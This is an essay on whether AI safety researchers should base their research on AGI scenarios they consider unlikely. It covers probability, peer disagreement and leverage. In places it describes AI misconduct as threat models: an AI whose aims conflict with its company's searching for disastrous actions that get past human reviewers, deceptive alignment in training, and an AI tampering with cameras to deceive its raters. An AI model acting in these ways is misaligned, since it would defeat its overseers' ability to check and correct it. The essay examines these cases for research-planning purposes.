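# Whether to plan your own AI safety research around a scenario you think unlikely

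## The question, and what it means to condition research on a scenario

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, especially systems so capable that people could no longer correct them or switch them off. Much of this work is preparation for systems that do not exist yet, and researchers disagree about which algorithms will drive those systems, when and how suddenly they will arrive, and what will go wrong. Given this disagreement, many researchers are happy to see colleagues work on possibilities they themselves consider far-fetched. Taking up such work oneself is a bigger step, and it isn't obvious when a researcher should.

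Steven Byrnes is a good example of the happy-to-see-it attitude. He studies the safety of "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means software that can figure things out and get things done the way human adults and societies can. The brain-like kind would do this with learning algorithms similar to the brain's, whether engineers copied them or developed them independently. Far more safety researchers work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post in his series on the subject, Byrnes sorts the possible routes to AGI into brain-like, "prosaic" (resembling today's best neural networks) and everything else. He thinks each is likely enough to deserve contingency planning, and he is "sure glad" that other people work on the routes he mostly leaves alone.

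His analogy is with someone in 1870 guessing what human flight would eventually look like. "Like birds", "like our best airships" and "like neither" were all sensible guesses, and all three turned out partly right. The Wright brothers drew heavily on large soaring birds but left out the flapping, used propellers, which airships already had, and added much of their own. Byrnes calls the example suggestive, which seems about right, since it was chosen in hindsight and every guess in it was partly right. A different guess, such as "shot from a cannon", would have contributed nothing.

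The case for contingency planning doesn't depend on the analogy. Nobody knows how long it will take to make a given kind of AGI safe, so researchers who wait to see which design succeeds may finish too late. Byrnes criticizes people who won't prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure of it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his January 2026 announcement of a revision of the series, he calls this a "bizarro-world reversal of Pascal's Wager", because they treat a small chance that nothing will happen as a reason not to prepare, whereas Pascal let a small chance of an infinite reward decide how to live.

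Byrnes revised the opening post again in June 2026 but kept his position. He still lists the three routes and says that anyone willing to prepare for all of them hardly needs to settle the odds. He puts the chance of AGI brain-like enough for his work to be very relevant at far above 50%, and expects it in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure about both ends of that range. He no longer says that LLMs will "plateau", because they might keep improving at some things indefinitely, as chess programs do, while staying bad at other things that matter more. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a review of his year posted on 4 December, names the same main threat he has worked on since 2019.

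The previous year's edition, *My AGI safety research* (2025), gives two reasons why Byrnes doesn't work on LLMs. His "diplomatic" answer is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so the field should hedge its bets, and far fewer people are working on the brain-like scenario. His "undiplomatic" answer is that he guesses LLMs won't reach AGI. If he became convinced that they will, the undiplomatic answer would no longer apply, but the diplomatic one still would, though less strongly. Only the diplomatic answer could persuade a researcher who already thinks brain-like AGI is improbable to work on it.

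### Endorsing and privileging

A scenario is a description of how advanced AI might develop and what could go wrong, specific enough for someone to put a probability on it. An example is "Developers build a brain-like AGI, give it a scoring rule that worked well in weaker versions, and lose control of it." "AI goes badly" is too vague. A person's credence in a scenario is the probability they put on it.

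Byrnes endorses safety work on LLMs, meaning he thinks it's good that some people do it, but he doesn't do it himself. He says he skims the literature just enough to know what he doesn't know. Privileging a scenario goes further than endorsing work on it, and means giving the scenario more weight in one's own research plan than its probability alone would justify. A researcher who gives brain-like AGI a one in ten chance but spends every working week on it is privileging it. Byrnes also spends his weeks on it, but he thinks it is much more likely than not, so he is mostly just following his beliefs.

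(Endorsing has limits too. Byrnes remarks in the 2025 review that practically everyone in the field thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make matters worse if they succeeded, and he includes himself. Being glad that people prepare for a scenario doesn't commit anyone to being glad about each thing they do.)

A researcher can think, without contradiction, that somebody should work on a scenario and that they themselves should work on something else. This is partly because a field has more effort to divide than one person does. A field has a research portfolio, which is a way of dividing its effort among scenarios or approaches. A field of a thousand researchers can put fifty of them on an unlikely scenario, but a single researcher who gives it a twentieth of a career will probably never learn enough to be useful.

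That reasoning isn't enough, because if all thousand researchers approve of the work but leave it to somebody else, the fifty places stay empty. Individual researchers need a reason to fill them, and its probability won't be a reason for those who doubt the scenario. The usual reason is leverage, meaning how much a given piece of work would improve the outcome if the scenario held. An improbable scenario can still offer a lot of leverage, for instance because hardly anyone has prepared for it.

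A researcher who goes is conditioning on the scenario: choosing research as if it held, whether or not they believe it. The word comes from probability theory, where it has two uses that are easy to run together. The conditional probability of A given S, written P(A | S), is the probability of A on the supposition that S is true. For any S with a probability above zero, the formula is

P(A | S) = P(A and S) / P(S).

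Working this out doesn't change P(S). An engineer can calculate how likely a town is to flood if the dam breaks without expecting the dam to break. Someone who plans research around an unlikely scenario is reasoning the same way. Statisticians also talk of conditioning on evidence, which means updating their other beliefs after learning S, but this researcher has learned nothing new about whether S is true.

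### Five reasons for assuming the worst

When safety researchers assume that something will go badly, people call the assumption far-fetched. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks these researchers often confuse several different defences of such assumptions. He began sorting out the defences after noticing that he had confused them himself. His list is useful for much more than pessimistic assumptions, because the right reply to "that's far-fetched" depends on a person's reason for making the assumption.

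Sometimes an adversary is looking for the bad case. Suppose a company has built an AI whose aims conflict with the company's, and ten smart people check everything the AI proposes for hidden traps. Only a minute share of possible actions would be both disastrous and subtle enough to get past them. The rarity of such actions is no reassurance, because the AI is searching for them rather than choosing at random. Shlegeris would agree with the critic that the feared action is unusual among possible actions, but he would still expect it. To change his mind, the critic would have to show that nothing is selecting for such actions, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard for the AI to find.

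Things can also go badly without any adversary, if most of the possibilities are bad. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this kind of argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. They thought training could produce such a model in more ways than it could produce an honestly aligned one. Here Shlegeris would concede nothing to the critic, and would say that his own bleak view of the situation is probably right and that they should argue about what the range of possibilities looks like.

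Shlegeris had confused these two reasons, and the confusion affects what counts as progress. Closing off some of the routes through a safety test achieves very little against a hostile AI, because the AI will take one of the others. The training process isn't hostile, so the risk there depends on how common the bad models are. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, humanity would have an even chance.

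Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. When they design a way to send private messages, they suppose that an eavesdropper reads all the traffic, though they don't think this is usually true. The assumption is simple to work with, and a scheme that protects messages under total surveillance will also protect them when nobody is listening. Some alignment researchers likewise design training methods on the assumption that they will have no tools for seeing inside the model. They expect to have some such tools, but they want a method that doesn't rely on them. Shlegeris, defending this approach, grants that the assumed situation is surprisingly bad, but says that a solution to it will probably work however things turn out, and that nobody has yet convinced him the assumption makes the problem impossible.

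That last condition can fail. In machine learning, being pessimistic about everything at once makes many problems impossible. The "no free lunch" theorems show roughly that, averaged over all conceivable problems, no learning method beats any other, so no method can promise good predictions in every conceivable world. More modest goals might still be achievable, perhaps including a robot that does not deliberately kill its owner. In practice, researchers choose one feature of the situation to be pessimistic about and stay realistic about the rest. If they choose badly, they can spend years on a problem with no solution when a milder assumption, grounded in experiments, would have carried over to future systems well enough.

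Shlegeris also lists leverage. A researcher may agree that a scenario is worse than what will probably happen, but work on it because a little more progress could change the outcome there, while the same progress would be unnecessary in a world that is already going well. Shlegeris thinks this is basically why many prominent alignment researchers, who put the chance of catastrophe well below 50%, study worlds that are worse than they expect. The same reasoning leads pessimists to study worlds that are better than they expect. Researchers who choose a scenario this way can agree that it is far-fetched and answer that they want to work where they can make the biggest difference.

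Finally, many small risks can add up to a large one, so it can be worth dealing with a danger that probably won't arise. Shlegeris doesn't think it likely that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there may be a hundred dangers about as plausible, and that eliminating them is worth some people's time. A software engineer described a similar problem at a mortgage start-up whose app depended on a dozen outside services. Each worked at least 95% of the time, but the app was down very frequently. If twelve services each worked exactly 95% of the time and failed independently, they would all be up together only 54% of the time.

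Mary Phuong, another AI safety researcher, proposed to Shlegeris that all this comes down to two questions: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you focus on worlds where they do? The reasons for belief include having an adversary, facing a range of possibilities that is mostly bad, and the planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting their plans to go better than they do, which Ryan Greenblatt suggested adding to the list. Someone persuaded by these reasons no longer doubts the scenario, so planning around it poses no special problem. The cryptographer's reason and the leverage reason are about focus, and they apply equally to someone who still thinks the scenario unlikely. The pile of small risks bears on both questions, because the chance that at least one of them occurs may not be low even though each is improbable. It is also usually a reason to work on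 many small fixes rather than spend a career on one. So a researcher deciding whether to spend years on a single scenario they doubt should mostly ask whether the cryptographer's reason or the leverage reason applies to them.

### Assumptions as research tools

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, turned the cryptographer's attitude into a working routine. He uses "egregious misalignment" to mean an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. He wanted a way of training AI that would avoid this regardless of what neural networks turn out to be like, so he alternates between thinking of a training method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. If he can tell one, he looks for a better method.

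In one method Christiano considered, an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any given action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans that lead to highly rated footage. In his failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do, finds a way to tamper with the cameras that no human would notice, and shows people a fiction more attractive than any future it could really bring about. He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long time off. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew about the world.

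Some stories fail even that test. In a more exotic one, the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, which can't work when the simulation has to include the computer running it. Christiano threw the story out for that reason, then found that a less extreme version brought the same difficulty back. So his routine rules out a story if it is impossible, but not if it is only improbable.

Taking on such a hard version of the problem lets him work faster, since thinking up one way for a method to fail is often easier than finding out how the method behaves in practice. He can also work with toy cases, and he doesn't need to know what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, which he considered high enough to gamble on, and he expected that a failed search would at least turn up the hard cases that make alignment difficult. That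 is his estimate of whether the research will succeed, and his approach never requires him to estimate how likely any of the failure stories is to come true. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted other people running experiments at the same time.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a different way to use an assumption. He found it hard to recommend anything because many actions that would help if AI developed in one way would do harm if it developed in another. He suggested "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He modeled the idea on the pollster's "nowcast", an estimate of who would win if the election were held today, which is easier to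 make than a forecast of the result on election day.

Karnofsky's nearcast concerns an imaginary company called Magma. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year, using methods already familiar in 2022, and it can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months of safety work without expecting a less careful rival to overtake it. These assumptions make it possible to discuss what Magma should test for, what it should train its systems to do, and when it should release them. Karnofsky acknowledged the scenario's main flaw, which is that a world that still looks ordinary a year before transformative AI would have to change very abruptly. He expected the real transition to be more gradual. He used the scenario anyway because it is easy to imagine concretely and because early arrival would leave the least time to think. He also hoped that repeating the exercise as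 the world changed would teach people something, though he declined to call this a good feedback loop.

Christiano and Karnofsky both reason from premises they don't hold, but Christiano's results depend less on those premises being true. An algorithm that survived every failure story would still be good if conditions turned out to be easier than the stories assume, whereas a plan for Magma might be bad advice if AI arrived decades later by some other route. Karnofsky therefore meant to relax the assumption afterwards and see which recommendations changed, and anyone who borrows his method needs to do the same.

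### Planning on a premise without believing it

Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that beliefs are not the only things that guide people's decisions. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and to accept it without believing it. A builder preparing a quote may take it as given that timber will cost the most it plausibly could, and on the same afternoon bet a friend that it won't. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence, which fits the research case well. Someone who takes it as given at work that AGI will arrive within three years makes real decisions about money on that basis, and may still reasonably pay into a pension.

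Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces it to Larry Laudan, who held in 1977 that a research tradition is worth pursuing if it makes progress faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer problems so far. On this view, a newcomer that has solved ten problems and solves ten more each year is the one to work on, though the one to accept may be an older tradition that has solved a hundred and solves two more each year. "Accept" here means something close to "treat as established", so Laudan's acceptance is nearly the opposite of Bratman's. More recently, *Rationally warranted promise* refines Laudan's distinction and treats the choice of what to pursue as an economic one.

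The comparison with AI scenarios shows that working on something one doesn't accept is ordinary scientific behaviour, but it holds only up to a point. A young theory can earn belief by solving problems, whereas research on a scenario doesn't make the scenario more likely. Byrnes could make rapid progress on the safety of brain-like AGI, for example, and brain-like AGI might still never arrive. Laudan's standard of speed therefore can't settle which AI scenario to work on, and researchers also have to consider how likely each scenario is.

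Conditioning research on a scenario is different from coming to believe the scenario because the belief is convenient. Suppose a researcher has spent six years learning to study LLMs and finds the arguments that LLMs will lead straight to AGI more and more convincing, mainly because the six years would otherwise have been wasted. Their credence has risen even though nothing about AI has changed. People can slip from planning on a premise into believing it without noticing, but the two are easy enough to tell apart if someone asks. A researcher who is conditioning can give the same probability before and after choosing the project, and would turn down an even-money bet on a scenario they think has one chance in ten. They can also agree that the scenario is far-fetched and still have a reason to do the work. A researcher who believes the scenario for convenience can't agree, because their reason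 for doing the work depends on the scenario being likely.

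## Deciding how likely the scenario is when informed people disagree

Someone who plans research around a scenario they think unlikely still needs to estimate its probability. People describe scenarios as "implausible" when they give them a 20% chance, a 3% chance or a 0.01% chance, and these call for different decisions. To be as worthwhile as work on a 20% scenario, other things being equal, work on a 3% scenario has to do about seven times as much good if the scenario happens, and work on a 0.01% scenario has to do 2,000 times as much.

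### Writing down something that can have a probability

In the earlier scenario, developers build a brain-like AGI, give it a scoring rule that worked well in weaker versions, and lose control of it. Two people could give this very different probabilities just because they're picturing different things. One may be thinking of the next ten years and the other of the whole century. One may count it as losing control if a system ignores its operators for an afternoon, while the other doesn't. They may also make different assumptions about how much safety research happens in the meantime. A researcher choosing a project mostly wants to know how likely the disaster is without that project. A better version of the scenario would give a date and say what the developers can no longer do, such as switch the system off.

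It often helps to break the estimate into steps. Suppose you give the scenario 5% and a colleague gives it 40%. You think there's a 10% chance that anyone builds brain-like AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance that they lose control of it if they do, which multiplies out to 5%. Your colleague also puts the chance of losing control at 50%, but thinks there's an 80% chance that someone builds it. You disagree only about whether it will be built by 2050, so there's no point in arguing about how dangerous it would be.

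*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write a detailed story of a catastrophe involving advanced AI. A separate group of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, would estimate how likely it is over a given period and how large the losses would be if it happened. The writers would publish the story with the estimates and start on another, while the underwriters kept revising their numbers in light of real events. Insurers already have some practice with scenarios this specific. A US government programme on terrorism insurance asked them how much they would lose if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023.

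Writing the stories is useful because nobody can put a probability on something they haven't thought of. In the simplest version of the model, suppose the imagined disasters carry expected losses of $10 billion a year, and an analyst who skips the exercise notices only a fifth of that risk. The analyst's estimate is then $8 billion a year too low.

A frightening story can seem more likely than it is, which is why the underwriters are separate from the writers. People who didn't write the story can approach it sceptically and give it a very low probability, which is presumably harder for writers who have just spent weeks making it coherent. This is only a proposal, though, and in the model it helps only if the underwriters are good at discounting exaggerated stories. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are too anxious, in which case the exercise can produce a false alarm.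 The terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it mainly involved estimating losses, whereas the hard part with AI scenarios is estimating the probability. Still, a single researcher can borrow the idea with little effort, by writing a page on the scenario and asking a few colleagues with no stake in it to estimate its probability separately, before they hear the researcher's own estimate.

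Estimating is also difficult when the scenario is a specific story. In another of the paper's examples, a terrorist gets an AI's help in making a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway trains on one February morning. The chance of exactly that is practically zero, because every added detail makes a story less likely. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail an estimator needs. An estimate used to choose research should cover every variation of the story that the research would help with. Details like the February morning are there to help people think and shouldn't lower the estimate.

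### How far to move toward a peer

Suppose you've read the arguments and put the scenario's probability at 5%. This is your independent impression, your credence before you adjust for what anyone else believes. Then you hear that an equally well-informed colleague says 40%. If people as sensible as you find arguments convincing that look weak to you, you may have missed something, so their views are evidence too. Your all-things-considered credence is the one you hold after counting that evidence, and it can differ from your independent impression without inconsistency.

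Philosophers disagree about how far you should move your view when another informed person disagrees with you. Those who take the conciliatory position think you should move it a long way. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who each work out in their heads how much each person owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They've done this many times, and when they've disagreed, each has been right about equally often. It seems clear that neither should stay confident, and Christensen thinks they should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He says much the same about two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, even though their methods leave room for judgement.

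Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give equal weight to your own opinion and that of someone you consider just as good a judge. Suppose you and such a friend disagree about the winners of a hundred close horse races, and each time you allow yourself to be 70% confident that you were right. Without learning who won any of them, you'd have to conclude that you got about 70 right and your friend about 30, and so that you're the better judge. This is absurd, since you've only compared your answers with your friend's and marked your friend down for disagreeing.

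Clever, well-informed people disagree about nearly everything interesting, but Elga argues that equal weight wouldn't leave people with no convictions, because most of those who disagree with you aren't your peers in his sense. He counts someone as your peer on a question when, setting aside your reasoning about it, you'd expect the two of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion.

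This reply is convenient for anyone who doubts an AI scenario. People who think brain-like AGI is unlikely may also disagree with its proponents about how far LLMs will go and how much the brain can teach engineers. They could dismiss the proponents' views on all of these questions at once and keep their 5%. But Elga says you still have to listen to the other side's arguments, and if you share most of your outlook with someone and disagree only about a few linked issues, you have to give their view real weight. He thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show. *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen, 2011) defends the rule that you must judge other people's credentials independently of your own reasoning on the disputed matter. Under this rule, you can't decide that someone isn't an expert just because she says 40% and you think that's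 silly. Most AI safety researchers have enough in common to rate one another on something outside the dispute, such as past predictions about machine learning.

The exception is an answer that is obviously crazy. If your friend says your share of a modest dinner is $280, you can reasonably assume they made a mistake. But an estimate of 40% isn't obviously crazy for a scenario that serious researchers spend their careers on.

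Steadfast philosophers think you can sometimes stay at or near your original credence. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim, but two people both misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. According to the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, though each has learned only that someone else made a similar mistake.

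Kelly thinks you should count both the original evidence and your peers' opinions, and weigh each by its strength. He imagines a mathematician who really has proved a conjecture, but whose colleagues, one after another, examine the proof and declare it unsound. The mathematician should become less sure, even though he is right. A proof is about as strong as evidence gets, and nobody has anything like one about how AGI will arrive, so even on Kelly's view the opinions of peers should count for a lot here.

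Elga and Kelly still disagree about whether you get any credit for having read the evidence correctly. Elga says you don't, because comparing verdicts gives you no sign that you were the one who did. Kelly answers that peers compare their reasons as well as their verdicts. If two thermometers disagree and you can't see inside either, you should trust them equally, but people can explain their reasoning, which lets you check it for mistakes. This only helps if you can recognise a mistake when you see one. Kelly's point still seems a good reason to go through your colleague's reasons before using the 40%.

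A permissivist would say that you and your colleague might both be justified, because the same evidence can support more than one credence. Kelly finds this plausible for small differences. If one person's credence is 0.7 and another's is slightly lower, and each has always thought the other's number reasonable, it's hard to see why either should have to change it when they meet. Denying this means holding that every body of evidence supports exactly one credence, and so that there is a single rational set of starting probabilities for everyone. Even the stricter Bayesians usually don't believe that.

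Christensen tests permissivism with an example of two doctors treating the same seriously ill patient. The first gives more weight to simplicity and is 65% confident in theory A, while the second gives more weight to fit with the data and is 35% confident in it. If theory A is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor can't reasonably grant that 35% is just as well supported and then prescribe the painful treatment because 65% is her own number. If the other doctor's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as hers, she has no reason to expect hers to do better this time.

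Estimates of 5% and 40% differ a lot, and a researcher choosing a project is in much the same position as the doctor, since the result depends on what is true. This counts against permissivism about AI scenarios, though the view is appealing there because the evidence is thin and people's estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Christensen also notes that rejecting permissivism doesn't commit anyone to an exact figure. The one right response to thin evidence may be a range of probabilities.

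Conciliation has a further problem when peers disagree about conciliation itself. A conciliatory philosopher who meets a steadfast peer seems required to become less conciliatory. Elga (2010) accepts in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice here, and instead defends views that are conciliatory on many matters but not about disagreement itself. These arguments give little support to a researcher who wants to stay at 5%. They leave it unclear exactly how far to move, but a researcher who really regards the colleague as a peer should probably move quite a long way.

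### Combining 5% and 40%

The simplest thing to do is average the probabilities:

(0.05 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.225, or 22.5%.

Another method averages the odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it's false, so 5% is odds of 1/19 and 40% is odds of 2/3. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(1/19 × 2/3) ≈ 0.187, which converts back to 0.187 / 1.187 ≈ 0.158, or about 16%.

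Averaging the probabilities makes sense if you think one of you has roughly the right picture of the world and you can't tell which. You then give 5% and 40% an equal chance of being right, which averages to 22.5%. The geometric mean of the odds fits better if you think you've both misjudged the strength of the same evidence. It gives about 16%, which implies that your odds were too low and your colleague's too high by the same factor, about 3.6.

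The geometric mean also gives the same result whether you apply it before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose you both agree that a new experiment's result is four times as likely if the scenario is true as if it's false. If you average the probabilities first and then update, you go from 22.5% to 54%. If you each update first, you go to 17% and your colleague to 73%, and the average is 45%. With the geometric mean you get 43% either way. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, found that Elga's more careful version of equal weight also depends on the order in which people take account of disagreement and of other evidence. (Elga himself says that equal weight doesn't in general mean averaging.) Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, argue that the most obvious versions are untenable for a Bayesian, so nobody should treat either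 formula as the official meaning of "equal weight".

A drawback of the geometric mean is that very small numbers have a huge influence on it. Anyone who says 0% pulls the result to zero, whatever everyone else says. With 0.01% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.3%. The 0.01% deserves that influence if someone worked it out carefully, but if it was just an emphatic way of saying "no", the ordinary average is safer. With 5% and 40%, the choice of formula is less likely to change a decision, and both results are well above 5%.

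### Why ten colleagues may count as one

Neither formula can produce a number higher than the highest individual estimate, yet sometimes the combined estimate should be higher. Suppose ten people all give a scenario 10%, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the scenario is true. Each moves to 18%. If they pool what they've found, they should be about 99% confident. But if all ten had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 18%. You can't distinguish these cases if you know only that ten informed people all say 18%.

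Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. A student who holds a view because the teacher holds it may be reliable, but adds no evidence beyond the teacher's view. Kelly also cites Hartry Field's point that people can fail to be independent even if they never influenced each other. If you know in advance that two people will react to the evidence in the same way, their shared view counts only once.

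If ten colleagues disagree with your 5% estimate, it's worth asking how they got their numbers before you change yours. If eight of them relied on the same forecast, you have perhaps three independent estimates. The same applies to colleagues who agree with you.

Judging how likely the scenario is gets much harder when people's estimates already include deference to others. Suppose one researcher reads the arguments and announces 40%. Nine others read them, and each privately arrives at 5%. The second to speak averages 5% with the 40% and announces 22.5%. The third averages 40%, 22.5% and a private 5%, and gets 22.5% again, as does everyone after that. A newcomer sees ten estimates, none of them below 22.5%, although nine of the ten people privately arrived at 5% and the ten private estimates average 8.5%. In a deference cascade like this, nobody made an obvious mistake, but the first speaker's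 opinion was counted repeatedly.

Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested adding the planning fallacy to Shlegeris's list, tries to avoid this in his own forecasts of AI progress by usually stating probabilities somewhat closer to the view he would hold without deferring to others. He admits he can't fully separate that view from one that includes deference, because he formed his views by talking to a wide range of people, and he doesn't think the difference matters much in his case.

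### Which number to act on and which to say

For deciding what to work on, the all-things-considered credence is the one to use. If your colleague is nearer the truth, the scenario won't be any less dangerous because you arrived at 5% honestly. A researcher who acts on the bare impression is making the same mistake as a doctor who prescribes on a private hunch after hearing a good colleague disagree. (It's a separate question whether a field as a whole learns more when its members back their own hunches.)

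The independent impression is usually more useful to other researchers, because they can combine it with other people's impressions without counting anyone twice. But it needs a label, because someone who hears "5%" may assume that it already accounts for everyone who says 40%. The easiest thing is to give both numbers, for instance "5% going by the arguments, about 16% after allowing for people who disagree". An official who wants a single number to plan with and won't be collecting anyone else's should get the 16%.

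None of this makes competing scenarios equally likely. Epistemic pluralism is the view that a field learns more when people pursue competing assumptions and methods side by side. Because this is a view about what to try, someone who accepts it can want all three of Byrnes's routes to AGI covered while giving them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Equal probabilities would also be arbitrary, because they depend on how the scenarios are divided. Brain-like AGI gets a third if the alternatives are "prosaic" and "everything else", but only a quarter if "everything else" is split in two, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

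For the same reason, the number of people working on a scenario is a poor guide to how likely it is. Some may have joined for Byrnes's "diplomatic" reason, that the field should hedge and hardly anyone was working on that scenario. They may think it quite improbable, so a newcomer who counted them as believers would overestimate its probability.

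## Weighing the probability against the difference your work could make

A researcher who settles on 16% for a scenario can't tell from that number alone whether to work on it, because the same years might do more good elsewhere. They also need to know how much a project would improve the outcome in each scenario, which is its leverage there. The usual way to combine probability and leverage is to work out an expected value. You multiply the probability of each scenario by the project's leverage in it, and add up the results:

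value of a project = P(S₁) × L₁ + P(S₂) × L₂ + …

If each project helps in only one scenario, working on an unlikely scenario is the better choice when the work would do enough extra good there to outweigh the lower probability. Suppose you give 16% to a scenario about brain-like AGI and 64% to one about LLMs. Working on brain-like AGI is then better if a year's work would do more than four times as much good in that scenario as a year's work on LLMs would do in the LLM scenario. If you gave brain-like AGI 5% instead, the work would have to do nearly 13 times as much good.

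A project can also have effects outside the scenario that inspired it, and the sum should include them. For example, a training method might do 10 units of good if AGI is brain-like, but 1 unit of harm in the LLM scenario by making developers overconfident. If those scenarios have probabilities of 5% and 64%, the method's expected value is 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14. Someone focused on an unlikely scenario can easily forget to check what their work would do in the one they think most likely.

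### The logistic argument

Some worlds are close calls and others aren't, and this has a large effect on leverage. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the 2021 post that contains his list of reasons for pessimistic assumptions, Shlegeris suggests a simple model of it. Perhaps humanity's chance of success is a logistic function of how much alignment progress people have made minus how hard the problem is. A logistic function traces an S-shaped curve, almost flat where success is nearly hopeless, steep in the middle, and flat again where success is nearly certain. If a is progress, d is difficulty and s is the chance of success, then

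s = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

The gain from a little more progress is the slope of this curve:

ds/da = e^(d − a) / (1 + e^(d − a))² = s(1 − s).

At s = 50% the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 1% or 99% it is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The same small amount of progress therefore does about 25 times as much good in an evenly balanced world as in one that is almost safe or almost doomed. The unit of progress is arbitrary, so 0.25 doesn't mean that anybody's research adds 25 percentage points.

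Shlegeris took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is about a drone start-up. Amber, who has money in the company, begs a security expert called Coral to help, since raising the chance that the drones are secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points, and puts the odds against this company at a million to one. Some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Coral thinks the effort could make a lot of sense for a project that starts with a 15% chance. Multiplying the odds by five would raise that chance to about 47%.

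The scenario's own probability now has to come in. Suppose a researcher gives 80% to a world where humanity has a 99% chance of success anyway, and 20% to a harder world where the chance is 50%. A little progress is worth

- 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.008 in the easy world,
- 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 in the hard world.

Work on the hard world is expected to make six times as much difference, although the researcher thinks that world is only a quarter as likely as the easier one. It would remain the better choice until the hard world's probability fell to about 4%. The researcher should therefore work on a world that is worse than they expect, even though they put the overall chance of success at 89%.

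For a pessimist the direction reverses. Replace the easy world with one where the chance of success is 1%, and the arithmetic comes out the same. The overall chance of success is now about 11%, and the researcher should work on the 20% chance that things are more hopeful than they seem. (Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of doom far above 50%, distrusts the way people go about planning for more hopeful worlds.)

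Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the same argument without the curve in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk he gave in London in May 2023. He divides possible futures into three kinds. In a "bumper" scenario, named after the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, AI turns out fine whatever anyone does, and in a "waterfall" scenario catastrophe comes regardless. In a "tightrope" scenario, people can avoid catastrophe, but only if they act carefully. Garfinkel thinks that people working on catastrophic risks should mostly "condition" on the tightrope, meaning they should plan as if they are in that scenario.

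He tells the worlds apart by how much protection people would need. In a bumper world, weak rules and modest defences would be enough, while in a waterfall world only some impossibly strict regime would be. The cases that deserve attention are those where the necessary protection is substantial but achievable. He also argues that measures can be far from sufficient and still be worth having, which suggests that the benefit grows gradually with the amount of protection rather than starting at a threshold. For example, safety standards that nobody enforces, or tests that are only moderately reliable, might lower the peak of the risk or shorten the time it lasts.

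Garfinkel's slides give tightropes special attention "all else equal". Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk goes further and advises people to act as if they're on a tightrope, however unlikely that is, because their actions don't matter anywhere else. That would be right if leverage in the other worlds were exactly zero. But suppose the tightrope has a 1% probability and a 50% chance of success, and a bumper world has a 99% probability and a 99% chance of success. Then progress is worth 0.0025 on the tightrope and 0.0098 in the bumper world, so the researcher should work on the bumper world.

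### What the 50% figure leaves out

A machine learning researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions questioned the 50% in a reply to Shlegeris's post. He liked the illustration but didn't think it gave a reason to choose 50% over other probabilities. He argued that if everyone else is working on worlds with a 50% chance of doom and nobody is working on worlds with a 90% chance, a newcomer should probably choose the 90% worlds. He also thought it plausible that progress is easier in a world with a 10% chance of doom.

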